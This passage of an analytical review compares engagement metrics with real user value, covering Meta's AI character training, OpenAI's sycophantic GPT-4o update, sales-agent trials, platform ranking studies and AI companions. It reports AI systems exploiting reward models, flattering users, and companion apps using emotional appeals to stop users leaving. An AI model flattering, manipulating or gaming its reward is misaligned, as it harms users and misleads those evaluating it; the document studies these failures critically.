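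Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Training had pushed the chat model towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably, as in the overoptimisation experiments with a "gold" reward model. Emoji use had also risen sharply, and they believed that too many emojis made the characters seem formulaic.

Meta then decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%, and that a large gap between the results on user and internal traffic is a warning sign. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement improved again. The rule seems sensible, but there is little evidence for the exact number, which comes from one failure among eight releases. Another part of the paper gives a limit of 70%. Neither number is a reliable guide for other companies, because a win rate depends on the reward model and the versions being compared.

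The ceiling also limits only one update at a time. Fifteen modest updates can add up to a large change, so the reward model has to keep up with the chat model. Meta's results suggest that it goes out of date quickly. A reward model trained on human preferences collected up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of the judgements in its latest batch, but with only 57.2% of those in the following month's batch. For judgements that people made while chatting with the model, agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, so the reward model was hardly better than guessing on the newer judgements. Meta had kept its instructions to raters fairly consistent, so the drop more likely came from changes in the conversations and replies.

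Meta used paid raters' preferences as its main reward because it had found several biases in users' thumbs-up reactions:

- People seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but they do react to the final answer. A reward model can therefore learn to favour a long answer over asking what the person meant.
- Many thumbs-up reactions come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The model can learn to reward flattery.
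- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role play and making images. The model can predict reactions by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
- A reaction may reflect how the user felt about earlier replies.

Meta still used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation to help choose training examples. It decided not to use them as the direct reward in reinforcement learning, where the chat model would have had more opportunity to exploit these biases.

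Removing a bias from the reward may not remove it from the replies. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, so it couldn't score replies higher for including them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and training strengthened this tendency.

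These tests measured engagement, which was Meta's stated goal, so they can't show whether people benefited from the characters. Version 12 failed because its users engaged less. By the same standard, a version that made lonely users dependent on a character would have succeeded if that dependence raised engagement within seven days.

A few of the other measures are closer to user benefit. On user traffic, the share of replies that refused a reasonable request fell from over 20% to under 5% across the 15 versions, while the share with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues count both changes as improvements, but the tone measure doesn't distinguish kindness from flattery or agreement with a bad idea.

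### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

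The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed in some cases. The post-mortem gives no figures for the individual changes, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

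OpenAI had several checks in place before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

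OpenAI considered holding back the update over the experts' impressions, but launched it because of positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was also a weaker check than it seemed, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just added to the reward. If users rate agreeable answers too highly, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, which then raises its score on a test that uses similar ratings. The test's other measures, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, may share this bias.

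In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if users come to regret flattering advice, but flattery may also raise longer-term measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes reporting by *The New York Times*, a version labeled "HH" internally did best in the A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. Return visits were the best predictor of newspaper renewals in the Medill research, but if the report about ChatGPT is right, they can also rise because a product tells people what they want to hear.

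OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release, from early usage, internal signals and user feedback. It isn't clear why the test users had seemed so satisfied. Perhaps people enjoy a single flattering answer, but realise the praise means little once they see the model praise one idea after another. Ratings of individual answers wouldn't capture that change. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results look good.

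### Two tests closer to sales

A company can compare messages by the purchases that follow them, but it needs a fair comparison group to tell whether the messages caused those purchases. Two deployments from 2026 show how much that comparison group matters.

*Bridging Search and CRM* (Kulkarni, A. and Shah, 2026) reports on a WhatsApp campaign by Flipkart, an Indian online retailer. The system looked for customers who had searched for something like "best smartphones" without clicking on anything. It researched suitable phones on the web, checked them against Flipkart's catalogue, and sent two or three recommendations the next day. Over 23 days it delivered 15,061 messages. Compared with Flipkart's past WhatsApp campaigns for phones, the click-through rate was about 285% higher and the share of messages read was about 8% higher.

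This comparison can't separate the effect of the messages from the choice of recipients. Flipkart selected affluent customers who had just been looking for a phone, and these customers would probably have clicked more than the average customer on an ordinary advertisement too.

The click count also doesn't show how many people clicked. The links drew 37,258 visits, about 2.5 for every message. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the excess to people forwarding the messages, which they take as a sign that the recommendations were useful. Forwarding is plausible, but the tracking codes identified only the day of the campaign, not the recipient, so the total could include one person opening all the links several times. If past recipients forwarded their messages less, the CTR comparison also reflects differences in audience size as well as interest.

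The read rate counts only the original recipients, so forwarding doesn't affect it. That makes its 8% rise easier to interpret, though the rise still reflects who received the messages. Like clicks on a headline, the read rate is a weak measure of the quality of what follows.

Kulkarni and colleagues examined orders from the 15 days after the messages and found a "substantial overlap" between the phones recommended and the phones bought, but they give no figures. Some of these customers would surely have bought the same popular phone without a message. If Flipkart had withheld messages from a random group of eligible customers, it could have compared their purchases with those of the recipients. The best evidence of value to recipients comes from a separate accuracy check, in which staff found the listed specifications correct for 99.1% of 2,218 recommendations.

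In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) used a much stronger design to test Javo, a sales agent that chats with visitors to shopping, travel and service websites. From May to September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 sites to Javo, to an otherwise identical agent based on GPT-5.2, or to no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the company's usual human chat staff instead.

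The main outcome was revenue per visitor, minus refunds and cancellations, on the 85 sites that sell directly. It included visitors who never opened the chat. People who talk to a sales agent were often already planning to buy, so comparing them with everyone else would credit the agent with those sales. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

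The trial also used guardrail metrics, which measure possible harms that must not worsen as the main metric rises. Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without an agent, and made 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors with Javo and 0.20 without. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's. These results make it less likely that the extra revenue came from misleading people, although return rates miss customers who keep an unsuitable product because returning it is too much trouble.

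Javo's training included examples that taught it not to invent discounts or product claims. These safeguards seem to have reduced its simulated sales performance only slightly. A version trained without them scored 7.13 out of 10 with simulated customers, compared with 7.01 for the full version, but it completed only 58% of tasks in a test of following shop policy, compared with 73%. Removing the accuracy penalty from Baidu's headline-writing model led to a similar tradeoff.

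The engagement rate would not have helped in choosing between the two agents. With Javo, 8.07% of visitors sent at least one message, compared with 8.06% for the GPT-5.2 agent, yet revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo. The engagement rates were bound to be similar because visitors sent their first message before either model had written a reply. The median conversation was eight messages long with Javo and six with the GPT-5.2 agent. Longer conversations coincided with higher sales here, whereas the extra searching in Bing's experiment was a sign of worse results.

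The size of the effect warrants caution because the two revenue results together imply that the shop earned about 6% less with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent (1.100 ÷ 1.169 = 0.94). This is a rough estimate, and a chat window might distract some buyers, but the result is surprising for a capable model with access to the shop's catalogue. Tannenbaum cites an earlier trial in which a chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service.

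The paper also has some inconsistencies. It gives the same number of visitors, 8.2 million, for the revenue analysis of 85 sites as for an analysis of all 100. In the comparison with human staff, the planned margin for calling Javo no worse was 10%, but the results give it as 7%. (Javo's result falls within either margin.)

Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that runs Javo, and many of the sites came through the author's clients and agency contacts. The paper does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed. An independent trial would show whether the 10% result can be repeated on other sites, and a longer one could show whether the additional customers bought again.

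## Platform studies that compare engagement with later use and stated preference

Unlike most live tests, some studies have recorded both engagement and a measure closer to real value, such as later use, stated preferences or health. The best-known examples from search and advertising are more than ten years old, so they are better evidence of how a metric can mislead than of how today's systems behave.

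### A bug that improved Bing's figures

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who hadn't found an answer searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. The broken version was a success by the measures Microsoft's executives used to judge Bing, which were its share of searches and its revenue.

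The number of queries that Bing handles in a month is

users × sessions per user × queries per session

where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test the design fixes the number of users, so only the other two terms can change. Satisfied people should start more sessions, but they should need fewer queries in each, provided that they find the answer and don't just give up. Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, which makes 20 queries. If worse results raise the queries per session to 2.4 and the user has only cut back to 9.5 sessions when the test ends, the total is 22.8 and the change looks good. If the user later drops to 8 sessions, the total is 19.2 and Bing has lost searches.

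Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judges experiments, and Kohavi and colleagues advise against pursuing revenue at the expense of sessions. Their account of the bug doesn't include how long it lasted or how it affected sessions, so the bug alone doesn't prove that users would have left. Better evidence comes from the separate experiment in which Bing deliberately worsened its results and users gradually came back less.

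Sessions per user is a suitable metric for a search engine because people use one to get something done and can easily switch to another. It is less suitable for a chatbot, since flattery may also bring people back.

### Effects that take months to appear

Google studied how people learn to ignore its search advertisements, or to pay more attention to them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that running an A/B test for longer wasn't enough, because a long test mixes the immediate effect of showing different advertisements with a slower change in how people respond to advertisements generally. The slower change is often small, and a new season or an unrelated software update can shift the immediate effect by more.

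Google's solution was to compare groups that see the same advertisements on the same day but have seen different ones in the past. It did this in two ways:

- After the test, both groups get identical advertisements. Any remaining difference in clicks comes from what people learned during the test.
- During the test, Google shows the new version each day to a fresh random sample of people who normally see the old one. It compares their clicks with those of people who have had the new version all along.

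A typical study lasted about three months. Across ten changes to the advertising system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

The learning rate k was about the same for all ten. To see how this affects a short test, suppose that extra advertisements immediately raise clicks by 8% but eventually make people 9% less willing to click. In the long run, clicks fall by 1.7% (1.08 × 0.91 = 0.983). If half of the learning takes 40 days, however, people are only 1.9% less willing to click after two weeks, and the operator sees clicks up by about 6%. Even after 90 days, clicks have only fallen back to about their starting level.

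People became more or less willing to click on advertisements depending on the quality of those they had already seen or clicked. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measured quality by the advertisement's relevance and the page it led to. Google then built a metric that predicts long-term effects from measurements available in a short test. In 2011 it changed its advertising auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They don't give revenue figures, and much else about mobile search presumably changed in those two years.

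Learning of this kind may matter less elsewhere. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, compared different densities of advertisements and found that, over three months, the long-term effect was much smaller than the short-term one. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, report a field experiment on 1,810 Facebook users in the United States and argue that users are more sensitive to a monetary price than to the amount of advertising. A platform can therefore add advertisements without losing many users, but those who stay may still find them annoying, which figures for continued use don't measure.

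Changes to what a platform recommends can also have one effect at first and the opposite effect later. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. The table shows three cases from that report and one, Facebook's notification test, from the 2026 workshop on long-term evaluation.

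| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by clicks and watch time, not clicks alone (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
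| Facebook sends only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent above the comparison group's after a year |

In all four cases, a test of a week or two would have favoured the version that people ended up using less. These cases don't show how common such reversals are, because companies and former employees are more likely to talk about a surprising result than an ordinary one. Most experts at the 2026 workshop thought reversals were rare. Kohavi and colleagues also explain that early trends are often illusory, and describe a test whose cumulative result improved steadily over its first four days.

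### Sending fewer notifications

Instagram has found ways to send fewer notifications without waiting a year for use to recover. Meta (2022) describes a model that picks notifications by their incremental impact, or how much each one raises a user's chance of visiting. A daily user might click on 30% of notifications but visit on 95% of days anyway, so a notification can raise their chance of visiting by at most 5 percentage points. An occasional user who clicks on only 10% might hardly ever visit without a reminder, so a notification adds almost the full 10 points. A model that predicts clicks would favour the daily user. Instagram's incremental model sent far fewer notifications than its click-based model, and engagement didn't fall.

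Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that demotes repetitive notifications, such as several about the same author. The system significantly reduced the number of daily notifications and raised the click-through rate (CTR), but CTR can rise without any additional clicks. If a system sends ten notifications and gets one click, its CTR is 10%. If it drops four that nobody would have clicked on, its CTR rises to 17%. The drop in volume is better evidence that recipients benefited, since they got fewer interruptions.

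Facebook now also predicts whether a person wants a notification. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, one signal for this prediction is how many notifications of the same type the person has clicked on, so the system still infers what people want partly from clicks. Someone who taps every birthday reminder just to clear it would look, on this signal, like someone who values the reminders.

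### Ranking a feed by engagement

Social networks mostly rank posts by how likely each user is to engage with them, which makes people use the networks more. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over the next three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter kept a random group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by predicted engagement effectively retains users.

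A chronological feed isn't necessarily better, either. In the 2020 experiment, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual feeds also had rules against low-quality posts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

In 2018 Facebook changed which kinds of engagement counted. Its news feed began to favour posts that it expected to produce "meaningful social interactions", such as comments among friends. This was meant to bring the metric closer to value, and Facebook's internal documents, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, show how little it changed what users reported:

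- In a test against a holdout group, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%.
- Other measures of satisfaction with the news feed, and of its relevance, changed insignificantly or barely significantly.
- A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing compared with a group that had gone without the change for six months.

A survey of that size can detect very small average effects. If the 100,000 were split evenly between two groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. But the average can change very little even when a few people are seriously harmed. If the change had lowered wellbeing by half a standard deviation for 2% of users and not affected anyone else, the average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations.

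These tests also compared groups of readers, not groups of publishers. If publishers began to write more angry posts because they drew more comments, users in both groups could have seen those posts, and the comparison would have missed much of the harm. In a 2019 internal analysis at Facebook, posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality under the company's own scoring system. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had written in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

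By 2021 Facebook had stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. This reversed part of the 2018 approach for the topics where the problem was worst in the company's own analyses. The reversal doesn't show that the 2018 change caused the problem, since highly engaging political posts were often misinformation in 2016 too.

Later changes to Facebook's algorithm made news less visible, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), which draws on 5.2 million posts by 40 national news organisations in the United States. A newspaper whose Facebook clicks fell in those years might have concluded that its headlines had got worse, when the real cause was that Facebook was showing them to fewer people.

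Facebook also tried asking people about individual posts. The New York Times' *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* describes how a team trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted those posts. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good apart from the decrease in sessions, and the team tried a different version.

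Bing adopted sessions as a metric to protect its users, but here that metric counted against a change that followed users' own judgements. This isn't quite a contradiction, because a post can be bad for the world and still give its reader a reason to come back.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The clearest published comparison between an engagement-based feed and users' stated preferences is a study of Twitter, now X, titled *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, and a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-based feed before the user could see them. They then showed each user both sets, mixed in random order, and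 asked about each tweet whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
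| Tweet makes the user angry | +0.27 |
| Tweet makes the user happy | +0.12 |
| User's view of the other political side | −0.17 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-based feed overall, but liked its political tweets less. Both differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be rated above a random chronological one about 52% of the time, and a random political tweet about 45% of the time. The engagement feed therefore doesn't mainly show people tweets they hate. But an increase of 0.06 seems small when the same kind of ranking makes people see so many more tweets.

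Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated most highly. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. Most of the improvement came from removing attacks on the user's own side and tweets by the user's political opponents, while attacks on those opponents remained about as common as before. When they broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell without users seeing more from their own side.

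The third feed had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A larger pool might have included civil tweets by opponents that people would have liked. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Since everyone rated both feeds once, the study can't show whether people who got the third feed for months would have used Twitter less or felt better.

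### Keeping people in a conversation

AI companions are chatbots that offer friendship or romance, and many of them earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They held 200 short conversations with each app, using GPT-4o to write the user's side. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of goodbyes met with an emotional appeal to stay, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never made such appeals, so the technology does not require them.

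The next experiment tested whether such appeals work. After talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes, 1,161 participants said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange with an imaginary app that included one of the replies. They rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

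| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to leave the app | Intention to criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Claim to hold the user back physically | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
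| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

Every appeal kept people talking longer, but the neediest and most coercive ones also made people much more inclined to leave the app for good. An operator that counted messages would mistake irritation for interest, because anger helped to explain the extra messages, some of which were complaints.

The curiosity hook is more troubling because it raised engagement most but didn't significantly raise either intention. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, average expected enjoyment after 15 minutes of chat was 57 with the hook and 58 without it, while curiosity rose from 52 to 68, so greater enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. The hook worked just as well after a five-minute chat. An operator using cancellations as a guardrail metric might catch the coercive replies but miss the hook.

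De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses such hooks. The experiment suggests something slightly different, because when asked directly, people rated the hook as significantly more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't seem to hold it against the app.

That result warrants some caution. The participants were judging one message from an app they had never used, and might feel differently after ten hooks in a week. The neutral reply was also a curt "Okay. That's all for now", whereas the earlier experiment had used a warm goodbye. The curtness may have put people off and made the hook look better by comparison. The reported averages are also compatible with a small effect, since they imply a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points below the neutral reply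 to about 3.5 points above it.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know how the apps they audited came to make these appeals. Training on engagement could produce them, but so could a developer's instructions or a model's imitation of clingy characters in fiction.

Extra use can also fail to help people reach their own goals. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week trial from May to June 2024 in which 81 people were randomly assigned to one of three versions of a nutrition chatbot. All three commented on each person's food diary. The basic version used fixed templates, the second had a language model rephrase them, and the full version added counselling from a fine-tuned model. In a separate earlier test, people preferred the rephrased messages about 65% of the time.

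Average use of the full version rose slightly, from 4.9 days in the first week to 5.1 in the last, while use of the basic version fell from 5.3 to 4.4. A company that tracked only active days would have called the full version a success, but diet and mood didn't consistently improve with either enhanced version.

Even the gain in use is doubtful. The full chatbot offered counselling every Friday, which would bring people back at least one day a week whether or not the advice was good. The number of messages also fell by about half in all three groups. Li and colleagues made 33 comparisons between groups across diet, mood and use, and two were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two. The trial had fewer than 30 people in each group, so it could also have missed a modest benefit. A model more capable than Llama 3 8B might have given better advice.

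### Choices against answers

Several of these studies treat what people say as a check on what they do. Many economists would do the opposite, because they think choices reveal preferences better than answers do. People give up time or money when they choose, but not when they answer a question. They may say in a survey that they want serious news because they would like to be the kind of person who reads it.

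The platforms' own experience partly supports this objection. Cunningham and colleagues report that small changes in wording can change the answers a lot, and that it is hard to get people to give anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. Platforms also choose the question. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A company could try questions until one supported a decision it had already made.

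Surveys are also scarce, so platforms train models to predict how people would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Ranking by predicted answers therefore matches what people say they want only weakly.

But choices have biases of their own. A small share of users accounts for most engagement, whereas a survey can sample users at random, although some won't answer. People can choose only from what the platform shows them, and they may act on impulses they regret, as in the model of moreish content. Default settings also influence choices. When Instagram's parent company required people to opt in to hiding their like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Both figures measure behavior, but they differ so much that at least one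 must be a poor guide to what people wanted.

The companion experiment gives more direct evidence against the objection. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after an emotional appeal, and in 75.4% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. Their messages count as engagement, but they are poor evidence that these people preferred to stay.

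Long-term behaviour is stronger evidence of what users want than a single click. Twitter users could switch to the chronological feed, and research from 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% did. The like-count example shows that people often keep a default they might not have chosen, but if most users had strongly disliked the engagement feed, more would probably have switched. Milli and colleagues' results fit this, since people slightly preferred that feed overall and objected mainly to its political content.

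It therefore seems sensible to survey people most often about content where their answers and clicks diverge. Facebook did something like this in a 15-day test in 2020, when it added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, a model trained partly on people closing or hiding posts raised the share of posts that users called worth their time by 3.3%.

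It is less certain whether survey-based ranking also keeps people on a platform. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 report's workshop were already using surveys about individual posts, and several said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this, and the early test of Facebook's "bad for the world" model suggests the opposite. Operators have a commercial reason to keep the details of any benefit private and little reason to publish a loss.

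## Field records of automated outreach

Most figures on AI-written sales email come from firms that sell the software or advice on using it, and these firms have even more reason than the platforms to keep bad results private. The figures are mostly reply counts, and the people emailed never signed up to hear from the sender.

### Opens and clicks without a reader

False opens from Apple's Mail Privacy Protection can hide the difference between two subject lines. If a is the share of recipients whose mail program loads every tracking pixel, and they open as much of their mail as everyone else, then

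measured open rate = a + (1 − a) × true open rate

Suppose 40% of deliveries register as opened whether or not the recipient opens them, and two subject lines have true open rates of 20% and 25%. The operator sees rates of 52% and 55%, so a 25% relative improvement looks like one of about 6%. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting the difference takes about 4,400 deliveries of each version instead of about 1,000.

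Korpak (2026), in *The AI SDR Post-Mortem* (SDR stands for sales development representative), calls opens meaningless for this reason and puts the inflation at 15–25%, without giving a source. False opens also make it harder to stop writing to inactive people, because an inactive person whose phone loads every image will look like a loyal reader for years.

Many companies run security software that follows the links in incoming email to check for malware, so some recorded clicks don't come from people. If scanners click in 3% of deliveries and people in 1%, about three-quarters of the clicks come from scanners. Operators can remove some of these by discarding clicks that come within a second or two of delivery, or clicks on a link that is invisible to people. The remaining scanner clicks will come mostly from companies with strict security, such as banks, so an agent that used clicks to decide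 whom to pursue could pursue people whose scanners clicked.

### One campaign, from replies to sales

Security scanners don't reply to emails, but reply counts still include out-of-office messages and responses from angry people. The table follows an invented campaign of 10,000 delivered emails from replies to sales. The second column shows what might happen if the operator sent the same email with a subject line that falsely presents it as part of an earlier conversation.

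| Outcome | Plain subject line | "Re: our call" |
|---|---|---|
| Replies of any kind | 400 | 520 |
| – out-of-office notes and other automatic replies | 150 | 150 |
| – refusals and requests to stop | 140 | 210 |
| – questions about who is writing, or what call | 30 | 100 |
| – interested replies | 80 | 60 |
| Meetings booked | 40 | 30 |
| Meetings held | 28 | 20 |
| Sales | 4 | 3 |
| Spam complaints | 8 | 35 |

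With the plain subject line, one reply in five expresses interest and one in a hundred leads to a sale. The misleading line raises the reply rate from 4% to 5.2% but lowers the share of emails that get an interested reply from 0.8% to 0.6%.

A careful operator could still choose the wrong version. Chance would almost never produce a gap as large as 400 versus 520 replies, but it would produce one as large as 80 versus 60 interested replies about 9% of the time, which fails the usual 5% test. The difference between four sales and three is too small to show which version sells better, so the complaints are the only clear warning.

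The number of automatic replies also varies with the time of year. If twice as many recipients were on holiday in August, the plain version would get up to 550 replies, and a self-rewriting agent that read only the total might attribute the increase to whatever it had changed in July.

Sorting the replies solves much of this, but the sorting has to be accurate because uninterested replies outnumber interested ones by four to one. Suppose a program sorts 80 interested replies and 320 uninterested ones, missing 10% of the first group and wrongly accepting 5% of the second. It will report 88 interested replies, of which 16 are false. If it also books meetings automatically, some of those false positives will become meetings and inflate the meeting count too.

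### AI-written and human-written sales email

The most detailed comparison comes from Digital Applied, a marketing agency that designs and runs AI sales campaigns. Its *AI SDR Real Performance* (2026) covers 50,000 AI-written and 50,000 human-written emails sent between October 2025 and April 2026. It counts any message that arrives within 14 days as a reply, including out-of-office notes, objections and unsubscribe requests. People then labelled the positive replies by hand.

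| Measure | AI-written | Human-written | AI rate ÷ human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reply | 4.1% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Positive reply | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.67 |
| Meeting booked | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.64 |
| Flagged as spam | 8% | 3% | 2.7 |

If these figures are right, reply rate overstates how well AI-written email performs relative to human-written email. AI-written email does about four-fifths as well by replies but only about two-thirds as well by meetings. In Digital Applied's data, the further loss occurs because fewer of the replies are positive, 34% for AI-written emails compared with 40% for human-written ones. About half of the positive replies led to a meeting in both groups. Digital Applied nevertheless suggests that AI gets the response and then loses ground later, when someone has to qualify the prospect.

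The agency calls the study an experiment, but it drew the emails from existing campaigns and matched them on features such as the recipient's role, the type of company and the age of the sending domain. It didn't match them on the time between emails, even though it found that timing had the largest effect on whether an email reached the inbox. The agency also says that many AI sequences had used one-day intervals by default, so some of the extra spam flags may come from hurried follow-ups rather than machine writing.

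Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Across all AI-written emails, 71% reached the inbox. The rate was also 71% for emails sent one day apart, and between 81% and 95% for those sent at longer intervals. These figures are consistent only if nearly all the emails were sent one day apart, which would mean the results for longer intervals are based on very few emails. The article, dated 26 April 2026, also quotes an internal review from May.

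The spam row combines reports from recipients with detections by filters, so it isn't a complaint rate. If it counted only complaints, even the human-written emails would be at ten times Gmail's upper limit.

The agency reports that AI-written email got a higher reply rate than human-written email for software companies, 6.1% versus 5.7%. These companies made up 28% of the data, or about 14,000 emails in each group, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. The article doesn't say how many of the replies were positive. Its writing advice also relies on reply rates that don't separate positive replies from others. AI-written emails of fewer than 60 words got a 5.1% reply rate and those of more than 200 words got 2.4%, but some of the extra replies to short emails may have come from people asking what the sender wanted.

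Estimates of how many cold emails it takes to get one meeting vary widely. Cirrus Insight, a sales software company, reports an average of 344 per salesperson and credits the figure to Gong, another sales software company. Digital Applied's rates imply 91 emails for human writers and 143 for AI. The companies may define a meeting differently, or one company's data may include better prospects, but a buyer who compared a result based on one figure with a target based on another could be off by a factor of almost four.

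SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, reported a higher reply rate than either group in Digital Applied's data. Korpak summarises an account by SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, who described six months of using five AI agents that sent 19,847 messages. The outbound agents got a 6.7% response rate, which Lemkin described as about double the industry average. That would put the average near 3.4%, well below Digital Applied's 5.2% for human writers.

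SaaStr's messages probably benefited from a well-known name, a clear idea of whom to contact and text people had already tested. Lemkin and a colleague also spent 15 to 20 hours a week supervising the agents, and performance dipped when they were busy. At Korpak's assumed rate of $150 an hour, that supervision costs $117,000 to $156,000 a year, which the response rate doesn't reflect. Korpak's summary doesn't include the share of interested replies or the resulting sales.

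The randomised trials closest to this comparison did not test it. Meta's email test measured opens, and the Javo trial covered people who were already visiting a company's website.

### What sellers and buyers report

Surveys can cover results that email logs omit, but their findings depend heavily on who is asked. In 2026, ValueSelling Associates and the magazine *Selling Power* surveyed 153 sales leaders and representatives for *The Most Effective Sales Prospecting Tactics in the AI Era*, which compares the answers with those from a similar 2018 survey. ValueSelling trains salespeople, so it benefits if companies conclude that human skill still matters.

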